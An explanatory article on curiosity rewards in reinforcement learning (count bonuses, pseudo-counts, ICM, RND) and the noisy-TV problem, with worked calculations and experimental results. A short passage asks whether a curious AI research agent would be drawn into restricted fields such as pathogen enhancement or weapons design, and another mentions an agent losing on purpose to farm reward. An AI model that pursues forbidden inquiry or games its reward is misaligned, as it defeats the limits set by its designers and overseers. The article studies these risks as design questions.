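# Curiosity Rewards Based on Prediction Error, the Noisy-TV Problem, and Restricted Scientific Fields

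## What is a curiosity reward, and why are agents given one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that score its results. Most rewards come from the task the designers set, such as points in a game. Designers add a curiosity reward to make the agent explore. A formula computes this reward from the agent's own experience or predictions, and it is larger for things the agent has rarely seen or could not predict. Research papers usually call it an intrinsic reward or an exploration bonus, and they call the task reward extrinsic.

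### An agent in a maze

An agent starts at the entrance of a maze and receives a reward only at the exit. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) sets out in full the standard vocabulary for describing such a task. The environment is everything outside the agent, including the maze. At each time step the environment is in some state, which includes where the agent stands, which way it faces, and which doors are open. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image of the wall ahead, which may reveal only part of that state. It then takes an action, such as a step forward or a turn, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which here is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, often a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training makes the actions that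 led to reward more probable.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that training aims at the largest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the one after, and so on. With γ = 0.99, an exit 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 at the entrance, and an exit 270 steps away about 0.07.

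Until the agent first reaches the exit, though, its reward is always zero, so training has no basis for favouring one action over another. The most common remedy is to mix in some random actions. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) calculated how long this can take in a simple maze, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, and every action moves it down one row and either left or right. It reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time. An agent moving at random succeeds with probability (1/2)ᴺ, so it needs about 2ᴺ attempts on average, or roughly 1.1 quadrillion for a 50 by 50 grid. An agent that always went right wherever it already knew how would reach the chest within 50 attempts.

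Each move to the right in the grid also carries a tiny penalty. An agent that explores only when its next step will teach it something will stop once it has learned which action leads right from the first cell, and it will never see the chest. Going right again would bring a penalty and teach it nothing immediately. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that also takes into account what an action makes it possible to learn later. Their method achieves this by randomising the agent's estimates of future reward. A curiosity reward can also produce deep exploration, because it enters the discounted sum like any other reward, so an unseen room ten steps away can affect what the agent does now.

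### Adding the second reward

The usual recipe, here in the form that Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, give it, is a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

The designers choose the number β (beta), which sets how much the curiosity reward counts relative to the task reward. In the maze, the agent now gets a small reward for each new corridor, long before it sees the exit. As the corridors become familiar, the curiosity reward shrinks and the task reward makes up most of the total.

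If the curiosity reward doesn't fade, an agent can gain more from it than from reaching the exit. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, settled on β = 0.05 for a set of Atari games. If the maze uses the same value, with γ = 0.99, and the curiosity reward at one spot stays at 1 on every step forever, the discounted value of staying there is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, five times the reward at the exit. A source of pure randomness can create such a spot, and researchers call the resulting failure the noisy-TV problem.

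When the reward does fade as it should, the gain can be large. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a test much like the maze above, set in nine rooms joined by corridors in the 3-D game environment VizDoom. The game gave a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt was limited to 2,100 steps. From a starting room 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity scored 0% and an agent with it scored 100%. From 350 steps, the agent without curiosity never succeeded, while the curious one reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, a rough figure because there were only three runs of each method. The researchers also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers. None of those agents reached the goal, which suggests that random variation in the reward is not enough and that the reward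 has to track what the agent has yet to learn.

### Wrong predictions and their causes

How can a program put a number on what it has yet to learn? Pathak and colleagues used the error of a prediction model, a second network that the agent trains alongside its policy. The model takes the current observation and the chosen action and outputs a guess at the next observation. Say an observation consists of three brightness values. The model predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the agent steps through a door, and the camera records 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and a prediction-error reward pays out that amount, up to a scaling factor. Training then adjusts the model so that its next guess at this doorway lands closer. After many visits the error is small and so is the reward. (The method in the VizDoom test, the intrinsic curiosity module or ICM, compares learned features of the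 images instead of raw brightness.)

A prediction can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. First, the model may have seen too few similar examples. Second, the outcome may be random. Third, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple to represent the pattern. Fourth, training may fail to find the best version of the model. Only the first cause makes prediction error a useful guide for exploration, but the error is a single number that combines all four.

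The most important distinction is between uncertainty that comes from ignorance and uncertainty that comes from chance. Someone who hasn't read a novel doesn't know how it ends, but can find out by reading it. Papers call this reducible uncertainty epistemic. Uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is irreducible, because even a thousand earlier rolls don't help predict it. Papers call this kind aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example in which the two kinds have the same odds. Someone who knows no Swahili may think the word "kichwa" is as likely to mean head as tail, just as a coin is equally likely to land on either side, but a dictionary would remove the doubt. Both kinds can also apply to the same object. Rolling a suspect die many times will show whether it is loaded, but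 the next roll will still be a matter of chance.

The boundary between the two is not sharp. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is random only relative to some model of it. An observer who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the toss better than chance. So what counts as noise for a curious agent depends partly on its sensors and its model.

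Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on which data the learner can get. Robin Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example that fits neither of the two standard categories. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from a place A, where every result is a coin flip unrelated to the bit. At another place, B, the result is the bit itself. However much data the learner gathers at A, its uncertainty about B stays at one full bit, while one observation at B removes all of it. In a version with some noise added, where a small share of the data comes from B, the uncertainty does fall, but n observations hardly reduce it unless that share is at least around 1 in n.

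This third case is much like a novel in a locked cabinet. The ending can be learned, but not by reading other books in the library. Young's example is an extreme case, since real subjects are rarely so completely isolated. Books refer to one another, and neighbouring sciences share laws.

To distinguish what an agent doesn't yet know from what is random, a curiosity reward has to measure how much the agent learns. One measure of this is information gain, which is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the agent in the maze thinks the exit is equally likely to be in the east wing or the west wing. A signpost that is always right removes the uncertainty, for a gain of one bit. A signpost that is right nine times in ten shifts the agent's beliefs to 90% and 10%, for a gain of about 0.53 bits. Rolling a die that the agent knows is fair gives zero bits,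 however unlikely the result. Formally, information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

### From 1990 to 2018

Both the simple reward and its main correction are more than thirty years old. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of how the environment reacts. He started from an idea he had published shortly before, which was to reward the controller, the part that chooses actions, whenever the model's predictions were wrong. As the model improves in one place, the reward there fades, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on.

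The same paper describes a flaw in this reward. In a partly random environment, the controller will settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable and collect reward even though the model cannot be expected to improve. Schmidhuber corrected this by rewarding the change in the model's reliability and adding it to any external reward, much as in the sum above. Later papers call this quantity learning progress, which is the prediction error before an observation minus the error after it. In a toy world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the new reward reduced the model's error on the fixed ones up to ten times faster than random search, which is a weak baseline.

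Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates the error-based reward to 1990, the improvement-based one to 1991 and a version based on information gain to 1995. The review describes such agents as "simple artificial scientists". It also explains how an agent could expect to learn from a place it has never been. For example, a room might contain red boxes that each hold a new, easily learned pattern and blue boxes that each hold noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn to open the next unopened red box, because earlier boxes of that kind led to learning progress. Schmidhuber warns that designers can always build environments in which curiosity makes an agent do worse at its task.

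Many researchers returned to the idea between 2016 and 2018, once they could apply it to agents that learn from raw images. Such an agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so counting visits is of little use. Bellemare and colleagues instead used a model that estimates how familiar an image is, and from its estimates they calculated a count-based bonus, a curiosity reward that shrinks with repeated visits. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Their agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

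Pathak and colleagues then trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies, plausibly because dying early kept it from seeing new scenery. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Because it never made the jump, it received no signal that anything was on the other side. In 2018 Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which trains a network to imitate a fixed random network instead of predicting the next image. With RND combined with the game's own score, their best agent often got through 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

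### Research agents and restricted fields

All of these agents explored games or toy worlds. An AI research agent works on scientific questions: it proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, and chooses what to do next. This definition doesn't require a curiosity reward, but choosing the next experiment is an exploration problem. A designer could therefore reward the agent for surprising results, or for results that improve its model of a subject, as Schmidhuber rewarded a controller in a world of 100 states.

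The designers of an AI research agent, or a government, may want it to leave some subjects alone. A restricted field is a line of scientific inquiry that the agent is forbidden to pursue or denied the data for. Obvious candidates include making pathogens more dangerous, developing chemical weapons and designing nuclear explosives. An agent under a prohibition may still have easy access to the material, with only a rule or a penalty against using it, while an agent denied the data has little or no access.

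Either way, the agent will have spent little or no time in the field and will probably predict its results badly. Many curiosity rewards are high under these conditions. Unlike television static, the field is also full of things to learn. Would it therefore attract a curious research agent, as noise attracts a simple one? If so, can designers write a curiosity reward that drives exploration everywhere except in that field?

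## How do the main curiosity rewards measure novelty?

Whether a restricted field would attract a curious agent depends on the formula for the agent's curiosity reward. Most well-known formulas belong to one of three families. A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a place. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards the agent for wrong predictions about the effects of its actions. Random network distillation (RND) rewards it for errors on an artificial prediction task unrelated to the game. All three rewards should fade as a place becomes familiar, but for different reasons.

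### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a tally. If N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, the count-based bonus is

β / √N

where β again sets how much curiosity counts. The square root comes from statistics. The average of N noisy measurements has a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many measurements halve the error. Bellemare and colleagues point out that an agent's uncertainty about rewards, and about where its actions lead, shrinks at the same rate. The bonus is therefore a rough guide to how wrong the agent's estimates could still be.

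The idea is easiest to see with slot machines. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the classic rule, known as the upper-confidence bound. At each turn the player chooses the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 100 plays machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 90 of them, and machine B has paid 0.4 over the other 10. A scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B scores 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the player tries B again, even though it looks worse. Under this rule the total loss from not always playing the best machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

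A bonus of β/N fades faster than one of β/√N. Over the first 100 visits to a state, with β = 1, the 1/N bonus totals about 5.2 and the 1/√N bonus about 18.6. A theoretical result from 2009, which Bellemare and colleagues cite, shows that no bonus as small as β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. The β/√N bonus never quite runs out, though. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves for a small environment with four possible observations that the total bonus grows without limit as the agent's life gets longer, while the average per step goes to zero whatever the agent does.

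### Counts for images that never repeat

For an agent that learns from images, the visit count N is almost always zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a pseudo-count, which behaves like a visit count but also works for images the agent has never seen.

The calculation starts with a density model, a program that estimates how probable an image is, given all the images so far. Its estimate for the current image is ρ (rho). The model then trains on that image once and estimates its probability again, which gives ρ′. The estimate rises sharply if the image was new to the model, and barely changes if the model has already seen many like it.

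To turn the jump into a count, the researchers supposed that the model's probabilities came from an imaginary tally, in which this image had appeared N̂ times out of a total of n̂. One more sighting should then raise both numbers by one:

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* contains a simple model with four possible observations, each given a starting count of one. Suppose ten observations follow, four of them red. The model's probability for red is then 5/14, or about 0.357, and after one more red it rises to 6/15, or 0.4. The formula gives N̂ = 5, which is the true count of four plus the starting count of one.

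For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues used a much larger but still fairly crude model. It shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, and multiplies the probabilities together. They tested it on Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, spent the next 250,000 trying to cross, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different positions each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of those figures and their ratio was wrong, but the count for the start was correctly higher than the count for the top.

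The model must never assign a lower probability to an image after seeing it, or the pseudo-count turns negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), a follow-up that tried better image models, adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. If a model instead kept moving every probability 1% of the way towards whatever it had just seen, the formula would give N̂ = 99ρ, which can't exceed 99 however often the image appears. The bonus would then never fall below about a tenth of β.

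In the games, the bonus for an image with pseudo-count N̂ was β(N̂ + 0.01)^(−1/2), with β = 0.05. The 0.01 prevents division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5, which an image gets when its pseudo-count is zero. An image with a pseudo-count of 1 gets about 0.05.

Bellemare and colleagues also proved a bound on information gain for models that keep a weighted set of hypotheses and update the weights after each image. The information gain from an image is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the image's pseudo-count. A high pseudo-count therefore means there is little left to learn from the image, but a low one doesn't guarantee that there is much to learn. The model is also learning which images tend to appear, which is different from learning how the game works.

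The main test was Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had found 15 rooms, while the same agent without it had found only two. (The researchers tracked the rooms by reading the game's memory, which the agent couldn't access.) The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. The bonus wasn't solely responsible for these scores, since adding it to a different learning algorithm, A3C, gave an average of 1,127 after 200 million frames in the most favourable of four game settings.

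In the A3C tests on 60 games, the agent failed to do at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. However, the bonus lowered scores in some games that need little exploration. In Up and Down, for example, the average score fell from about 34,400 to 8,700.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

ICM instead measures how well the agent can predict the results of its own actions. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the problem with predicting every pixel by describing an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so a reward based on pixel errors stays high forever, even though the leaves don't affect the agent.

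"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" sorts everything that can change an agent's view into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it (such as moving leaves). A curiosity reward should respond to the first two groups and ignore the third. The paper's Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) is meant to do this with three networks that train together.

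The first is the encoder, written φ (phi), which compresses an observation into a list of numbers called features. The original version took four consecutive greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels and produced 288 features.

Next comes the inverse model. It receives the features of two successive observations, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action the agent took between them. If the picture has shifted to the right, the agent probably turned left. The inverse loss is

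L_I = −ln p(a)

where p(a) is the probability the model gave to the action the agent really took. A confident correct guess of 0.7 costs 0.36, and an even guess among four actions costs 1.39. Training adjusts the encoder as well as the inverse model, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify actions.

The forward model works in the other direction. From the current features and the chosen action it predicts the next features, φ̂(s′). Its loss is half the squared error, summed over all the features:

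L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The curiosity reward is this loss multiplied by a scaling factor η (eta). Training reduces the forward model's error, while the policy learns to go where that same error is large. In the experiments, the networks minimised 0.8 L_I + 0.2 L_F.

The inverse loss also stops the encoder from outputting the same 288 numbers for every image, since those features would be useless for guessing actions. If the encoder had only the forward loss to minimise, it could do this. The forward model would then always be right, and the agent would get no curiosity reward.

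The positions of the leaves don't help predict whether the agent turned or walked forward, so the inverse loss doesn't train the features to include them. Leaving them out also lowers the forward loss. The argument is weaker for the other driver's vehicle. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include it because it could hit the agent, but its position is of little use for predicting which action the agent has just taken. The argument also doesn't cover randomness that the agent can set off itself, such as a television with a remote control.

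The VizDoom experiments compared ICM with a version that had no inverse model and predicted pixels. The two learned at about the same speed when they started 270 steps from the goal, but the pixel version never succeeded from 350 steps. The researchers then covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise at the shorter distance. ICM still scored 100%, while the pixel version did much worse than it had without the noise. This supports the claim that ICM's features leave out what the agent can't affect. However, the noise was an easy case because it always occupied the same part of the image and was unrelated to the agent's actions.

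Pathak and colleagues also tested whether the agent was learning skills or memorising one map. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved it to other levels. On level 3, which looks similar, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. An agent trained from scratch on level 3 averaged 42 after 5 million iterations. On level 2, which is set at night, the agent from level 1 covered 32 at first. After 1.5 million iterations there it reached 466, slightly more than an agent trained only on level 2 reached in 3.5 million.

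Further training on level 3 had the opposite effect, reducing the average distance from 319 to 98. The researchers attribute the drop to an obstacle that the agent kept running into and couldn't pass. The agent already knew everything in front of the obstacle, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero, as it is meant to in a familiar place. With no other reward to learn from, its policy slowly got worse. The researchers compare this to boredom.

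### Imitating a random network

With RND, the prediction task is an arbitrary one. It uses two neural networks that take an observation and output a list of numbers. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to give the same output as the target. If f is the target and f̂ the predictor, the curiosity reward for arriving at observation x is

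‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target outputs 0.3 and −1.2 for a certain screen, and the predictor outputs 0.1 and −0.7. The reward is the sum of the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. The target's numbers have no meaning and only give the predictor something to learn for each observation, so its error indicates which observations it has been trained on.

The error falls with familiarity because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros, which stood for places the agent had seen many times, and a second digit, which stood for a rarely visited place. They varied the share of the second digit while keeping the total number of images the same. The predictor made smaller errors on new images of the second digit when it had trained on more examples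 of that digit.

In principle, the predictor could learn to match the target's output exactly on every input, since a network with the same weights would. The reward would then be zero even in places the agent had never seen. The digit test suggests that ordinary training doesn't make the predictor generalise that far.

RND avoids two of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list. The target network always gives the same output for the same input, so randomness doesn't cause error. The predictor network can be made large enough to represent the target, so limited capacity doesn't cause error either. The remaining error comes mostly from too little training on similar inputs, and otherwise from failures of the training process.

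In an idealised case, RND's prediction error measures reducible uncertainty. A standard measure of this uncertainty is the disagreement within a deep ensemble, a group of networks that train on the same data from different random starting points. The networks agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's average error is proportional to the ensemble's variance. A predictor with K outputs is equivalent to an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

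Real networks are finite and can behave differently, but in the idealised case the formula for the variance contains only the inputs the networks trained on, not the outputs they learned. In that case, RND measures how much a new observation differs from past ones, regardless of whether there is anything to discover there. That makes it closer to a visit count than to ICM, and *RLeXplore* (2024), a software toolkit for curiosity rewards, classes both RND and pseudo-counts as count-based methods.

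### Making RND work in practice

RND normalises both the images it receives and the curiosity reward. The target network's weights never change, so it can't adapt to very bright or very dark images, and its outputs might hardly vary from one screen to the next. The program therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays for a while beforehand to supply the first averages. Prediction errors can also be far larger in one game than in another, or early in training than late, so the program divides the curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's curiosity returns (discounted sums of curiosity reward).

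Many learning algorithms train a value estimate, which predicts the total discounted future reward from the current position. Burda and colleagues' agent trains two separate estimates, one for the task reward and one for the curiosity reward, and adds them together.

The curiosity and task returns are separate because they treat "game over" differently. The curiosity return continues past the end of a game. The researchers give the example of a player who tries a risky jump towards what might be a secret room. If future curiosity rewards stopped counting when the game ended, the player would be too cautious, because a failed jump would rule out any reward for later discoveries, even though the player can start again and the secret room will still be there. The task return stops when the game ends, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and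 repeat this forever.

Separate estimates also permit separate discount factors. The best results came with γ = 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for curiosity. Raising the curiosity factor to 0.999 made the agent perform worse. But when both returns stopped at the end of a game, an agent with two estimates did no better than an agent with one.

Most of the experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, spread over 128 copies of the game. The average final scores in three of the six games were:

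| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| With RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Same agent, no curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Same agent, error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

The third row gives the most informative comparison because only the prediction task differs. The agent in that row used the current observation and action to predict a random network's output for the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, it got stuck on a source of randomness in the game and did worse than the agent without curiosity.

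RND made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and none of the agents scored any points on average in Pitfall!, where rewards are extremely rare. The results also don't show that RND is better than pseudo-counts, because the RND agents trained on about 20 times as many frames as Bellemare and colleagues had used to reach a score of 3,439.

An agent trained with only the RND reward, without access to the game's score, regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and in one run it found 21. The agents rarely finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works once, and the last two doors are both locked, so a player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND copes well with the short-term consequences of a choice but not with long-term plans. Their agents also tended to linger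 near hazards such as moving skulls.

### One room, visited 1, 4 and 100 times

Suppose an agent keeps returning to the same room, which looks the same each time. With β = 0.05, the count-based bonus is

- 0.05 on the first visit
- 0.025 on the fourth
- 0.005 on the hundredth

A count-based bonus halves with every fourfold increase in visits to a room, regardless of what the room contains or what the agent does there. A bonus based on pseudo-counts would follow a similar curve but would probably fall more slowly, because pseudo-counts can be much smaller than real counts.

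ICM computes its reward from the forward model's prediction error at each step, so the number of visits to a room doesn't determine the reward. On the first visit, the model may already predict some steps well, such as a turn to face a wall, if other rooms have similar walls. By the fourth visit its errors will usually be smaller, and by the hundredth they should be close to zero for everything the agent does often. But if the agent has pushed a certain door only once, pushing it again could still earn a large reward.

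Randomness behind the door would be a bigger problem. Suppose the door leads to one of two corridors with equal probability, and the corridors differ in a single feature, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The forward model's best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time and the reward stays at 0.125η no matter how often the agent visits.

RND avoids this problem with the door because its reward depends only on what the agent sees on arrival, and both corridors soon become familiar. In the room itself, the reward is high on the first visit (unless the agent has already seen many rooms like it), lower by the fourth, and probably close to zero by the hundredth. It is hard to say how quickly it falls in between. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that RND's bonus is a distance between network outputs, with no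 natural unit, and that its rate of decline depends on the details of training. The normalisation makes the decline even harder to predict, since the same error can produce different rewards at different times.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

The early successes came from games chosen because they are hard to explore. Curiosity rewards help less on easier games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several methods with the usual way to explore, which is to take occasional random actions. On a set of Atari games that included many easy ones, ICM and RND only matched random exploration, and pseudo-counts did worse than it on every game but one.

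Seven years later, RND is still a standard point of comparison. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new reward against RND and against a method that sorts observations into bins and counts the visits to each. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a reward for learning progress got results in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Some newer methods closely resemble RND. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with a distribution of random targets and adds measures to keep the networks able to learn as the reward changes.

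The best results on the hardest Atari games now come from systems that borrow parts of these methods. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) kept RND's error but stopped training a policy to pursue it. They argue that such training wastes experience because the reward changes constantly as the agent learns. Instead, they run many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. When one copy fails, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy. Ties are common because points are so rare in these games, and RND's error breaks them. A policy then learns from the successful routes. The method needed about a tenth as many game steps to explore as curiosity-trained agents did, and among methods without game-specific knowledge it set records in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture by a wide margin. It requires a simulator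 that can return to any saved position, which most physical experiments can't do.

ICM's main idea has survived in a similar way. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that teaches itself skills lasting many steps, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. It rewards each skill for changing a feature of the scene that normally changes slowly, because a large change in such a feature often means the agent has reached somewhere new. A countdown timer also changes slowly, whatever the agent does, so a skill could be rewarded for the timer's changes. To prevent this, Wayfarer learns its features by guessing its own actions, much as ICM does, but from observations that may be several steps apart. Among agents that learn from a single stream of play, it had the best overall results on ten difficult games, though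 it too failed to score in *Pitfall!*.

Researchers have also applied the original rewards outside games. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) uses ICM in an agent that searches for objects in a branch of pure mathematics, where success is rare. Several groups have tried using curiosity rewards to train language models to reason. *Count Counts* (2025), for example, uses count-based rewards.

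Counting is awkward for written reasoning because two pieces are almost never identical. *CDE* (2025) tried grouping them by meaning and counting each group, but the groups didn't separate different ways of reasoning well enough, so it used the model's own signals of novelty instead. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (November 2026) returned to counts, using pseudo-counts learned by a network. It averages the pseudo-counts of all the decisions in a chain of reasoning and trains the model on the chains with the lowest averages, so that training favors rarely tried approaches.

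The same kind of error can also penalize novelty instead of rewarding it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses an RND-style error this way. A language model writes several answers, and a second model scores them. The penalty counts against answers unlike those the system has seen before, because their scores are less trustworthy.

### When each reward falls to zero

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reasonably proposes that a curiosity reward should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work. None of the rewards above is certain to meet this standard. Even RND can fail if observations are noisy. In a small test world, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that RND's reward stayed high in a region where the agent's observations kept changing at random, because the predictor always had unfamiliar outputs to match.

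The conditions for reaching zero differ, but each of them requires experience of the place itself or of places much like it.

| Reward | What it needs in order to fall to zero | What keeps it above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | An ever-growing number of visits to exactly the same state | Observations that never repeat |
| Pseudo-count bonus | Many similar images, and a density model that learns more slowly over time | Images unlike any before, or a model that never slows down |
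| ICM | Repeated tries of each action, with results that the forward model can predict from the features | Random results that show up in the features, or actions the agent has rarely tried |
| RND | Enough training on similar observations for the predictor to match the target | Observations that keep changing, or that the agent has rarely seen |

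## Why does an agent rewarded for prediction error stay with noise?

A prediction-error reward should fade as the agent learns. In front of a random screen it never fades completely, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose one pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability at every step, and the model predicts some number m. Write X for the pixel's value and μ (mu) for its average, here 0.5. The prediction misses by X − m, which is the sum of X − μ and μ − m. Squaring that sum gives

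(X − m)² = (X − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(μ − m) + (μ − m)²

Over many steps the middle term averages out to zero, because X − μ does. This leaves

expected squared error = variance of X + (μ − m)²

The variance is a property of the screen, and training can only change m. A model that predicts 0.8 has an expected error of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Training moves its prediction towards 0.5, where the second term disappears and the expected error reaches its minimum of 0.25. In a corridor that always looks the same, the variance is zero, so training can remove the whole error.

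Mavor-Parker and colleagues average over all the training data the model might have received, which splits the second term into two parts. The first is bias, the model's average error. The second is the variation that comes from which limited set of data the model happened to see. More data reduces this variation, so it is the part a curious agent should look for.

### A corridor and a screen

Suppose the error in a new corridor falls as 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and the model already predicts 0.5 for the flickering pixel. The rewards are then:

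| Visit | Corridor | Screen | Corridor, total so far | Screen, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.08 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 1.25 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 5.19 | 25 |

The screen and the corridor give equal rewards on the fourth visit, and the screen gives more on every visit after that. By the thirteenth visit, the screen's total reward is also higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for staying forever is 25 at the screen and about 4.7 in the corridor.

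The agent might still leave the screen for another new corridor, but only if it is close. If each visit takes one step, the first three visits to a new corridor yield 1.08 more reward than three steps at the screen. Each step through familiar rooms reduces this gain by 0.25. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worthwhile only if it includes no more than four such steps, counting the way back. The agent therefore explores only the immediate surroundings of the screen.

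Changing the measure of error doesn't help. Many papers use surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that with unlimited experience this reward converges to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness, and not to zero. A fair coin always yields an average of one bit per toss and a fair die about 2.6 bits per roll, so the agent would prefer the die. With squared error, the reward also depends on contrast. A pixel that flickers randomly between black (0) and white (1) yields 25 times as much reward as one that flickers between the grey levels 0.4 and 0.6.

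*Curiosity-Critic* tests the effect in a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each square in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent 11% of its time in the left half early on, and almost none by step 15,000 of 35,000. At the end, its model's average error on the left half was about 7.1, no better than an untrained model's, while an agent that moved at random reached about 2.3. The layout suited random movement because the grid had no walls and every agent started on the border between the halves. A random agent would have done much worse in a maze.

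### Fifty-four environments and a television

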